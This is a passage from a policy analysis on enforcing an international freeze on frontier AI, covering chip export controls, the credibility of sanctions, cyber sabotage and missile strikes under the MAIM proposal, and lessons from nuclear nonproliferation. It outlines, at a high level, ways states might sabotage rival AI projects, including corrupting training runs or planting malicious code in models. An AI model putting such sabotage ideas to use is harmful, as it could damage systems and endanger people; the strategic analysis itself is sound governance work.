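China would probably find the enforcer's motives easier to believe if American companies accepted the same ceiling. It now has good grounds to see the controls as an attempt to stay ahead, since the Bureau's January 2026 rule refers to the need to maintain America's "technological superiority". The Cairo Review argues that aiming the controls at China has made cooperation on AI safety harder. A shared ceiling would greatly weaken China's grounds for suspicion but not remove them, because a freeze would leave the United States with more chips and better existing models. Goldstein and Salib's warning about permanent second place applies even more to a halt than to a slowdown, because China would have no permitted way to catch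 up.

A freeze would make the enforcer's own chip companies a bigger problem than they are now. Their main customers buy chips to train new models and to run existing ones, and a freeze would remove the first reason. Customers could also switch the chips they had used for frontier training to inference, so for a time chip sales might fall by more than training's share of demand. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to look for buyers abroad. Even with enormous demand at home, it increased its spending on federal lobbying nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, according to Bauerle Danzman. ASML and Tokyo Electron would have a similar reason to sell more equipment to China if factories elsewhere ordered less.

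A freeze would also change how some of the current safeguards work. The January 2026 rule forbids exports that would delay American customers' orders. If those customers stopped ordering, that condition would no longer restrict anything. The cap of half the American volume would still limit exports, and would tighten as American purchases fell, so Nvidia would probably focus on getting it removed.

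Data-centre operators would have unused chips to rent or sell. Nanos and colleagues report a smaller case of this after the November rule, when operators who had signed up Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips within weeks. Authorised buyers might take the unused chips, but a sudden surplus would also make cheap chips available to smugglers.

The enforcer could limit the surplus by capping production, as the MIRI draft allows, and compensating the companies. It could also buy the unwanted chips. A million H100s would cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices, which a large coalition could afford. The government would then have to destroy the chips or put them under foreign inspection, because a government stockpile of that size would look to a rival like preparation to break the freeze.

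## Would threats of sanctions, sabotage or attack be believed?

Chip controls do little against a government that already owns enough chips or can make its own. To stop such a government, the enforcers would have to make threats that it believed before they acted on them. If a coalition bombs a data centre, even successfully, it has failed to deter the people who built it.

### What a threat needs

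MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) takes seven conditions for deterrence from the academic literature. Three concern the line that the target must not cross: it must come before the dangerous act, the enforcer must be able to see a violation, and the target must know where the line is. The target must also believe that the enforcer can carry out the threat and would accept the consequences of doing so. The penalty must outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target's leaders must care about what they stand to gain or lose.

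A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP gives the enforcers a clear line, although small sites can cross it undetected and it becomes a worse measure of danger as algorithms improve. The conditions about ability and will are harder to meet.

Strategists distinguish two kinds of threat. In deterrence by denial, the enforcer convinces the target that its project will fail, for example because missiles will destroy the data centre. In deterrence by punishment, the enforcer threatens to harm the target in some other way, perhaps by cutting off its export markets, even if the project might succeed. MIRI notes that denial is often less likely to escalate, but it has to make failure almost certain.

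The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that every deterrent threat also contains a promise not to harm those who comply. A man with a gun can stop an intruder only if the intruder believes that standing still will keep him from being shot. Likewise, a government has no reason to comply if it expects its rivals to attack or exploit it anyway. The MIRI draft's ban on regime change serves as such a promise.

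A simple calculation shows when a threat to attack is believable. Suppose the enforcer expects a project to do it harm H, and an attack would have a chance s of stopping the project at a cost C. The enforcer gains by attacking only if

sH > C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that H is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 10. The attack would prevent an expected harm of 50 at a loss of 10, so the target should take the threat seriously. But suppose the target has nuclear weapons, and the enforcer sees a 5 percent chance that attacking leads to a nuclear war in which it would lose 2,000. That raises C to 110, so the enforcer would attack only if H were above 220. The target cannot observe H, so it has to guess how afraid the enforcer is.

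### From protests to missiles

An enforcer risks little by applying diplomatic pressure, so its threats to do so are easy to believe. The pressure may be enough to dissuade an ally that depends on the enforcer for its defence, or a government that is still undecided. A government already committed to a secret project has presumably taken diplomatic protests into account.

Sanctions hurt more but take effect slowly. Western governments threatened Russia with severe sanctions before February 2022, but it invaded Ukraine anyway and was still fighting there more than three years after they were imposed. Sanctions have helped bring some would-be nuclear states to negotiate, but they would have less time to work against an AI project, because a large data centre can pass the MIRI draft's limit within days. The threat of sanctions could still deter an investor or a small trading nation from breaking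 the freeze. Enforcers that sanctioned China would also have to withstand its retaliation, including the loss of rare earths.

A cyberattack can work much faster. Saboteurs could corrupt a training run or damage the chips, but MIRI argues that either would mostly cause delay. Developers constantly measure a model's performance during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Hardware is harder to replace, but an attack rarely reaches all of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. If a worm destroyed 11 percent of a cluster's chips and training speed fell in proportion, a 90-day run would take about 101 days.

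Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that an attacker could sabotage a model by hiding malicious code in it, or merely claim to have done so. The owner might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes. This could reduce what a defector gains even if the attacker never stopped the training.

Delaney ranks six ways to sabotage a rival's AI, starting with the mildest. The first three are cyberattacks, covert physical sabotage (such as cutting cables or damaging grid connections), and the assassination of leading researchers. A large electrical transformer can take more than two years to replace, so attacking a site's power supply might delay its work longer than attacking its software. Assassination has a poor record. Most analysts blame Israel for killing five Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, but Iran still learned to enrich uranium to higher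 levels during that period.

A conventional missile strike could destroy a data centre in minutes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to fit easily underground. But the strike has to come before training ends, because staff can copy a finished model to another country in hours and the engineers would still know how they made it. To rebuild, the owner would need new chips, which would be much harder to get under a freeze that controlled chipmaking than in an open race. A strike could therefore delay a country that imports its chips by years, but one with its own chip factories by much less.

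The last two of Delaney's six are a nuclear strike on AI infrastructure and a nuclear explosion high above a country, which would destroy electronics across much of it. The explosion might set AI back by years, but it might also disable hospitals, water supplies and other services that need electricity. Few governments would believe such a threat from a coalition whose purpose was to prevent a catastrophe.

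An enforcer's most believable threats tend to be its weakest. A government will attempt sabotage even when it will probably fail, because it has little to lose by trying, but it will hesitate to launch a missile strike that could end the project.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should restrain one another by threatening sabotage. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

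The argument starts with a government's fear that a rival about to build superintelligence might control it and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten the government's survival, so it would rather sabotage the project than wait. If every major power understands this, none will openly try to build superintelligence, because each expects the others to sabotage the attempt.

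For such threats to work, governments have to believe that superintelligence would be decisive, and they have to notice a rival's progress in time. The project must be vulnerable, and its owner must back down instead of going to war. Delaney uses these assumptions to make a rough forecast for the case where the United States leads. Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would give way. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a plan with several uncertain steps can be unlikely to succeed even if each step is likely.

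MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers deter attack with the threat of retaliation. Under MAIM, states would instead strike before a rival finished its project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. They add that a saboteur need not be identifiable, because a government that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason not to start it.

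Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation partly exists already, and they want governments to make it more stable. Governments would tell each other which actions would provoke sabotage and how the response would escalate. The main such action would be starting an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Governments would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. Later they would add inspections.

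MAIM is not a freeze, because states could keep improving their models as long as nobody tried to leap ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen each country's own AI industry. States would therefore keep engineers who understood the latest methods and could recognise a rival's work. An enforcer that didn't build frontier AI would gradually lose that expertise. But under MAIM, a state that was attacked would have good reason to suspect that the attacker wanted to overtake it.

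### Could rivals see the line and hit the target?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would often misjudge each other's progress, because they can count chips and data centres but can't observe a better algorithm in the same way. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that needed far less computing than its American competitors. Arnold also describes the opposite error, in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States sabotages the project, mistaking it for a bid for superintelligence. Spying might reduce such mistakes, but spies who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too.

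Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections, which would improve visibility. MIRI considers this circular because a government cannot threaten to punish violations it cannot see, and it would get the inspections only if the threat had already worked. To avoid this, the government would have to threaten something other than the AI project, and states have reason to resist that kind of blackmail. Members of a freeze would avoid part of this problem by accepting inspections when they joined, but outsiders would not.

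Critics also object that the red line is hard to define. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is unmistakable. Nobody could identify the day AI took over AI research. MIRI expects a state to hand this work over to AI gradually, so that no single step would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. One weakness of their example is that everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a company could automate its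 research for months before a foreign government was sure. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at chipmaking or at large concentrations of chips. A freeze with a compute ceiling does roughly that, so its enforcers would have an easier task in this respect than the parties to MAIM.

The objections to the attack itself apply equally to a freeze. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on a few large sites, and would eventually let developers pass today's frontier without such sites. They conclude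 that sabotage could slow AI development for a time but probably not stop it permanently. If companies also became good at resisting cyberattacks, missiles would be the only remaining means of attack.

In two series of tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players acting as the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides usually continued, but more slowly. These results are weak evidence because the players faced no real losses, but they are consistent with the technical argument.

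MAIM also needs companies' security to be neither too weak nor too strong. Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that companies would have to keep out terrorists while leaving rival governments able to watch and sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that hardening a project would delay it, cost its owner money and, if the owner also refused to negotiate, reveal hostile intentions. But companies have ordinary reasons to protect their models from thieves, so a rival could learn little about their intentions from strong security.

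Some RAND researchers recommend making AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's projects, while dispersing and defending their own. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. These measures might make a race safer, but they would make it harder to enforce a freeze by force later.

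Rehman and colleagues also object that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is attacked, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage still slows the project, raises its cost and serves as a warning of worse to come. A mutual freeze answers the objection better, because a state that complies also gets its rivals' restraint, which it would lose if it built in secret and they attacked. The difference between complying and being attacked then depends on whether the state trusts the others to keep their side of the agreement.

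### Four attacks on nuclear programmes

No state is known to have bombed another's AI project to stop it from advancing. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which have had very mixed results.

| Attack | Damage | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | Destroyed the French-supplied Osirak reactor | No agreed figure, but Iraq was close to a weapons capability ten years later |
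| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | Destroyed a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar | Apparently permanent |
| Stuxnet on Iran, around 2009 and 2010 | Broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz | Up to two years according to American officials, much less according to sceptics |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants | A few months in a leaked intelligence assessment, about two years according to American officials |

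The Osirak strike seems to have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the attack. It had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, and the reactor was poorly suited to that purpose. After the attack, Saddam Hussein's government started a secret programme to enrich uranium. That route was technically harder, so the strike caused some delay, but it also gave Iraq a stronger motive and led it to hide its work.

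Syria did not react this way. It had built its reactor with North Korean help and could not easily replace it. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could deny that there was anything to avenge. Nobody can say whether Syria would have tried again if civil war had not begun in 2011.

Stuxnet, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, broke Iranian centrifuges without killing anyone or starting a war. Iran replaced them within months. Obama administration officials estimated the total setback at 18 months to two years, but they had an incentive to judge their own operation favorably.

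The attacks on Iran since June 2025 were much larger, and they have left outsiders knowing less about its nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

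Nobody outside Iran can account for its uranium either. Before the bombing, inspectors could measure the stockpile to a fraction of a kilogram. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. That uranium was enriched to 60 percent, and by the agency's yardstick it would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

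The 2025 strikes did not settle the dispute with Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. A ceasefire that began in April collapsed in July, and the conflict had not ended by early December. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear sites were among the targets in the new war. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

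The timing of the attacks also damaged assurance. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 while American and Iranian officials were in negotiations that had begun that April, and the attack of February 2026 came three weeks after they resumed talks. Another government under pressure to give up a project might conclude that negotiating would not protect it from attack.

These cases suggest that a strike's effects last longest when the target cannot replace what it has lost. Syria depended on a foreign supplier, while Iran could make its own centrifuges. A small country that trained AI on imported chips would resemble Syria, provided the enforcers controlled the supply of new ones. China would be more like Iran, but with far more industry. Four cases are too few to prove the pattern, and AI poses an extra difficulty because a defector can copy a finished model. A coalition that bombed one data centre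 would also have to expect to lose its inspections of all the others in that country.

### If the target has nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when these attacks took place. Nuclear powers have been much more careful with each other. American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964. In 1969, when China had a small arsenal, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react to such an attack, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union went ahead.

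In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state with well-protected nuclear forces can answer any threat to something it values enough by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using a few weapons. An enforcer could not safely invade North Korea, for example, even with an overwhelming advantage in conventional arms. Fearon doubts that AGI would change this, because no attacker could test a plan to destroy every missile at once, and the defender could add decoys or move its weapons.

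Some attacks on nuclear powers are still possible. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was already defending itself against an invasion, so it had less to lose than a coalition that broke the peace. A limited attack on a remote data centre might not start a nuclear war either, but the enforcer could not be sure beforehand.

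The main danger is that the target might see a strike meant to stop one training run as an attack on computers that its armed forces and economy rely on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a government could wrongly conclude that a rival was training its most advanced system at a particular site, fire missiles at it and set off a nuclear exchange. Covert sabotage carries less of this risk, but an enforcer that denies responsibility finds it harder to explain what the target must do to make the attacks stop.

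A nuclear-armed target could also make threats of its own. In another chapter, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into protecting them, threatening to retaliate, and offering reassurance or rewards. Mueller is writing about countries racing to develop AI, but a defector could use all three against the enforcers. It could move its chips into hardened sites and threaten the enforcers' data centres, which would still be running permitted AI. Or it could offer a partial deal to the coalition member most afraid of war.

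A threat to attack China, Russia or the United States over a violation would therefore be hard to believe unless the enforcer thought its own survival was at stake. Even then, early in a project the danger would still seem uncertain, and the enforcer would want to wait for better intelligence. Later it would have a stronger reason to attack, but the target might already have copied the model.

### Does giving up frontier AI make the threat more believable?

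A coalition that does not build frontier AI is better placed to reassure the governments it wants to stop. A government that stops its project at the request of a racing rival might be at that rival's mercy a few years later. If the enforcers have stopped too, it gives up less security by complying. Delaney similarly argues about MAIM that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, but would be more willing to settle if China accepted limits too.

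Abstaining is also evidence of sincerity. A government that has closed its own frontier programmes and let its companies lose a great deal of money probably means it when it calls superintelligence a threat to humanity. A government that hopes to build superintelligence first has reason to say the same about its rivals' projects, even if it doesn't believe it. Abstaining would therefore lead the target to raise its estimate of H in the earlier calculation, making the threat to attack more believable. Other countries might also be more willing to join in sanctions if they did not think they were protecting someone else's monopoly.

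There are good arguments on the other side. The enforcers would give up matching the defector's progress, one of their most natural responses, though Gan's model suggests that fear of a race would make a threat to resume building hard to believe anyway. Their cyber units would have to work with frozen AI models while the defector's models might improve. Over the years, the enforcers would also have fewer engineers with recent experience of frontier training who could tell what a suspicious project was doing.

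A defector might also doubt that the governments enforcing the freeze would carry out their threats. A government that gave up a valuable technology because of the danger has shown that it takes catastrophic risks seriously, and nuclear war is one of them. It might talk itself into waiting for one more inspection or round of talks. The defector could encourage this delay by moving slowly and keeping each violation small.

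The balance of these arguments depends on the target. The aircraft and missiles needed to destroy a data centre in a small country existed long before frontier AI, and so did the financial power behind sanctions. The enforcers would therefore lose little against such a country by not building frontier AI themselves, and they would gain support. Better AI models might improve covert sabotage against a nuclear power, but an open attack would be extremely dangerous with or without them. The enforcers would have to rely more on assurance in that case, and abstaining strengthens it.

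This argument rests on theory, because no historical case tests it cleanly. The United States and Israel, which carried out the four attacks in the table, both have nuclear weapons. Neither Iran nor Iraq had any when Iran bombed Osirak in 1980 and Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr several times. But the two countries were already at war, and for most of that time Iraq was secretly trying to build a bomb.

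## What does nuclear nonproliferation show when the enforcers keep the weapons?

For more than fifty years, a few nuclear powers have tried to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while keeping their own. They have mostly succeeded, so their record is some of the best evidence on whether states could enforce an AI freeze. But some of their success may have depended on keeping their own weapons.

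### An unequal bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a bomb before 1 January 1967. They promise not to help anyone else get one. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear plants. In exchange they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Article VI of the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. A member can leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give three months'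 notice, whereas the MIRI draft would require twelve months.

The treaty had large gaps at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out, some with active weapons programmes. An article on the history site Bunk compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary but does little to stop anyone crossing it. Members agreed to the treaty for 25 years, then made it permanent in 1995. It now has 191 members. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

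### Thirty-one countries that considered the bomb

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Two published summaries of the paper give different counts of the countries that launched a programme, 16 and 17.

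On the higher count, 14 countries explored building nuclear weapons and went no further, and seven more started a programme but never got a usable weapon. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. It is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it made itself, although Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads they had inherited.

Outside the five recognised nuclear powers, five of twelve weapons programmes succeeded. The world has lived with these failures of nonproliferation because new nuclear powers do not usually use their weapons. An AI freeze with the same record would have failed completely if any one of the five successful projects had produced an uncontrollable superintelligence.

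Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of a political scientist who studies nonproliferation. Some governments would have decided against the bomb even without enforcement, because it was expensive or would have alarmed their neighbours. We therefore cannot tell from these numbers alone how much of the decline was due to enforcement.

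### What held the others back

*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) gives the United States much of the credit for how few countries have nuclear weapons. Since 1945, American governments have tried to slow, halt or reverse the spread of these weapons to allies and enemies alike. Scholars usually study treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive attacks separately, but Gavin uses historical evidence to argue that American governments used all of them for this purpose. He argues that they acted mainly out of self-interest, to protect the country from nuclear attack and keep their freedom of action abroad.

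Four scholars assessed this argument in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017). One, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, thinks Gavin makes American policy look too consistent. In the late 1950s the United States shared nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and in 1960 a congressional committee found that American control over some of those weapons had become dangerously weak. Nuti argues that Washington changed its policy mainly because the Soviet Union had become able to strike American territory, which made it much riskier to give allies access to the weapons.

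The United States also made exceptions when it needed a country's help. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Defence Secretary Harold Brown said of the American objection, "we will now set that aside for the time being", and Pakistan went on to build a bomb. With Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, American officials eventually settled for asking governments not to test or announce their weapons, so that other countries would have less reason to copy them. Members of an AI coalition would face similar choices whenever they needed help in a war from a country they suspected of cheating.

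Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions are more effective than they appear, because the threat of them deters some governments from starting a weapons programme. Most governments that were sanctioned kept building, but those were the ones the threat had failed to deter. Suppose ten governments want the bomb, and seven of them depend on American aid and trade. Those seven expect sanctions and never start. The other three have little to lose, so they start, and they carry on after being sanctioned. A count of imposed sanctions would show three failures and leave out the seven programmes that the threat prevented.

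The numbers in that example are invented, but Miller has evidence for the pattern. Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s with laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring sensitive nuclear technology. In a thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller found that countries dependent on the United States then became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and that this deterrent effect explains most of the decline in countries pursuing them. Sanctions could also stop an existing programme if the government depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment. The evidence is statistical, so some other change in the same years might account for part of the decline.

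The United States could not have enforced nonproliferation alone. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that it worked with the Soviet Union, often privately, to force reluctant countries to comply. Each superpower wanted to share the burden and to make sure the other did not exploit its restraint. This was feasible only because most countries complied voluntarily, preferring a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. Coe and Vaynman support their model with historical records of the NPT negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the NPT greatly reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

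Coe and Vaynman think this cooperation began only in the 1960s because the superpowers had by then learned from France and China that allies became harder to manage once they had the bomb. Nuti puts more weight on Soviet fear of West Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said privately that a bomb in India or Pakistan would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one could lead to a third world war. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the NPT by then, and India was a useful counterweight to China.

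On either account, two hostile superpowers enforced a rule together because both expected to benefit. That is encouraging for a freeze led by the United States and China. But the NPT let both superpowers keep their weapons, so neither had to give up its strongest means of defence to cooperate.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Two governments that feared invasion gave up weapons programmes largely because they depended on the United States.

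South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country in 1971. President Park Chung-hee's government arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Once American officials realised what the plant was for, they warned that the whole relationship was at risk, including military protection and the financing of a power reactor. Canada also held back a reactor sale. Park gave up the French plant in January 1976. South Korean interest in the bomb revived when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw more troops, a plan he later largely abandoned.

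Taiwan started work on nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The United States pressed it to stop in 1976 and 1977, but some secret work continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, escaped to the United States. American officials then made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. By then the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, but Taiwan still needed American arms and reactor fuel.

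Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that a security guarantee may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons unless the protector also threatens to abandon it. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic assurance*, is more doubtful about coercion. He finds it easier to keep an ally from starting a programme than to make it stop, and thinks that once a programme has started, the most effective way to stop it is to use the ally's economic and technological dependence. South Korea's reaction to troop withdrawals suggests that stationing troops in an ally's country also makes the guarantee easier to believe.

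### North Korea

The same methods failed against North Korea, which did not depend on the United States for anything essential. It joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal.

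The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed many people in Seoul. North Korea instead agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held for about eight years, although construction of the reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

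Sanctions have made North Korea's weapons more expensive but haven't stopped it from building them. China could do the most economic damage, but it has never wanted to risk a collapse that would send refugees across its border. Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a brief from January 2026, describes how even limited cooperation broke down. China supported earlier sanctions but began calling for relief in 2018, and Russia has relied on North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. A single great power could protect an AI project in the same way if it thought the project more useful than dangerous.

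The 1994 agreement with North Korea gained time, which is one purpose of a freeze. But North Korea used some of that time to prepare a second route to the bomb.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the NPT when it secretly began trying to build a bomb. IAEA inspectors visited twice a year and did not notice, though some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research complex they were visiting. They checked Iraq's records of its declared nuclear material against what they could count, weigh and seal, but had little authority to ask whether the declaration was complete.

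Iraq also separated uranium by a method few people expected, using large electromagnetic machines of a kind the United States had built during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Export controls focused on more modern equipment, and much of the information about the old machines was public. Iraq's machines were discovered only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with far greater powers. A secret AI project could likewise use old chips or wasteful training methods that a leading company would never choose.

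Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, trace the later reforms to this failure and to similar problems in North Korea. The most important was the Additional Protocol of 1997. Governments that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear activity, including research and the manufacture of some equipment, and let inspectors into more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for enriched uranium. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it.

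Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but an AI chip keeps no such trace of the models trained on it, and its owner can erase the logs. Allison and Herzog also observe that governments have usually improved their detection methods in bursts after a crisis, while commercial technology that can help cheaters improves all the time. The IAEA had several years to learn from Iraq because Iraq had not finished a bomb, but the inspectors of an AI freeze might not get a second chance.

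### Did enforcement depend on having the bomb?

Some of the enforcement clearly did not depend on the enforcers having nuclear weapons. The United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan with loans, arms sales and reactor fuel, all of which it could have withheld without having any nuclear weapons. Canada, which never built a bomb, added to the pressure on South Korea by refusing to sell it a reactor. The European Union, most of whose members have no nuclear weapons, placed an oil embargo on Iran in 2012. A coalition that stopped building frontier AI could also use this kind of economic pressure, at least against countries that needed its markets or chips.

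Having nuclear weapons helped the enforcers more by giving them expertise. The teams that searched Iraq after the war included specialists from American weapons laboratories, who could recognise equipment that a civilian inspector might have missed. AI enforcers that had stopped building frontier AI would gradually lose the equivalent expertise.

The clearest advantage of keeping the weapons was the nuclear umbrella, the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. About thirty countries rely on it, including Japan, South Korea and Germany, all of which could have built their own weapons. The promise meant that allies could give up the bomb and still have its protection. An enforcer without frontier AI would have no frontier model to offer an ally in place of the one it asked the ally not to build.

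The enforcers of an AI freeze might be able to protect their allies without having frontier AI themselves. South Korea wanted protection from neighbours that were already armed, but under a working freeze no country would have the forbidden AI, so allies would need protection only from a defector. The enforcers could still use their armies and nuclear weapons to protect a country from invasion, and could help it defend its computer networks. These guarantees would lose much of their value if a defector's AI could disable the forces behind them, so allies would want above all to know that the enforcers would stop the defector in time. According to the review forum, Coe and Vaynman consider this kind of expectation crucial to nuclear restraint, because a government is more willing to hold back if it expects the great powers to restrain its neighbours too.

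Written promises would probably not be enough to reassure an ally asked to give up frontier AI. When Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads in 1994, it received assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent arms and money but no troops. An ally would have good reason to want a stronger guarantee, such as foreign forces on its soil, like the American forces in South Korea, that a defector could not attack without starting a wider war.

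Countries under pressure would also need assurance that complying would benefit them. Miller (2019), writing for the Center for a New American Security, recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief when a government accepts a deal, and sometimes the removal of sanctions imposed for other reasons. Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment in 2015. The United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond them and was bombed in 2025. This history makes the next government harder to convince, and the enforcers would have the same problem whether or not they built AI themselves.

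### Resentment and stability

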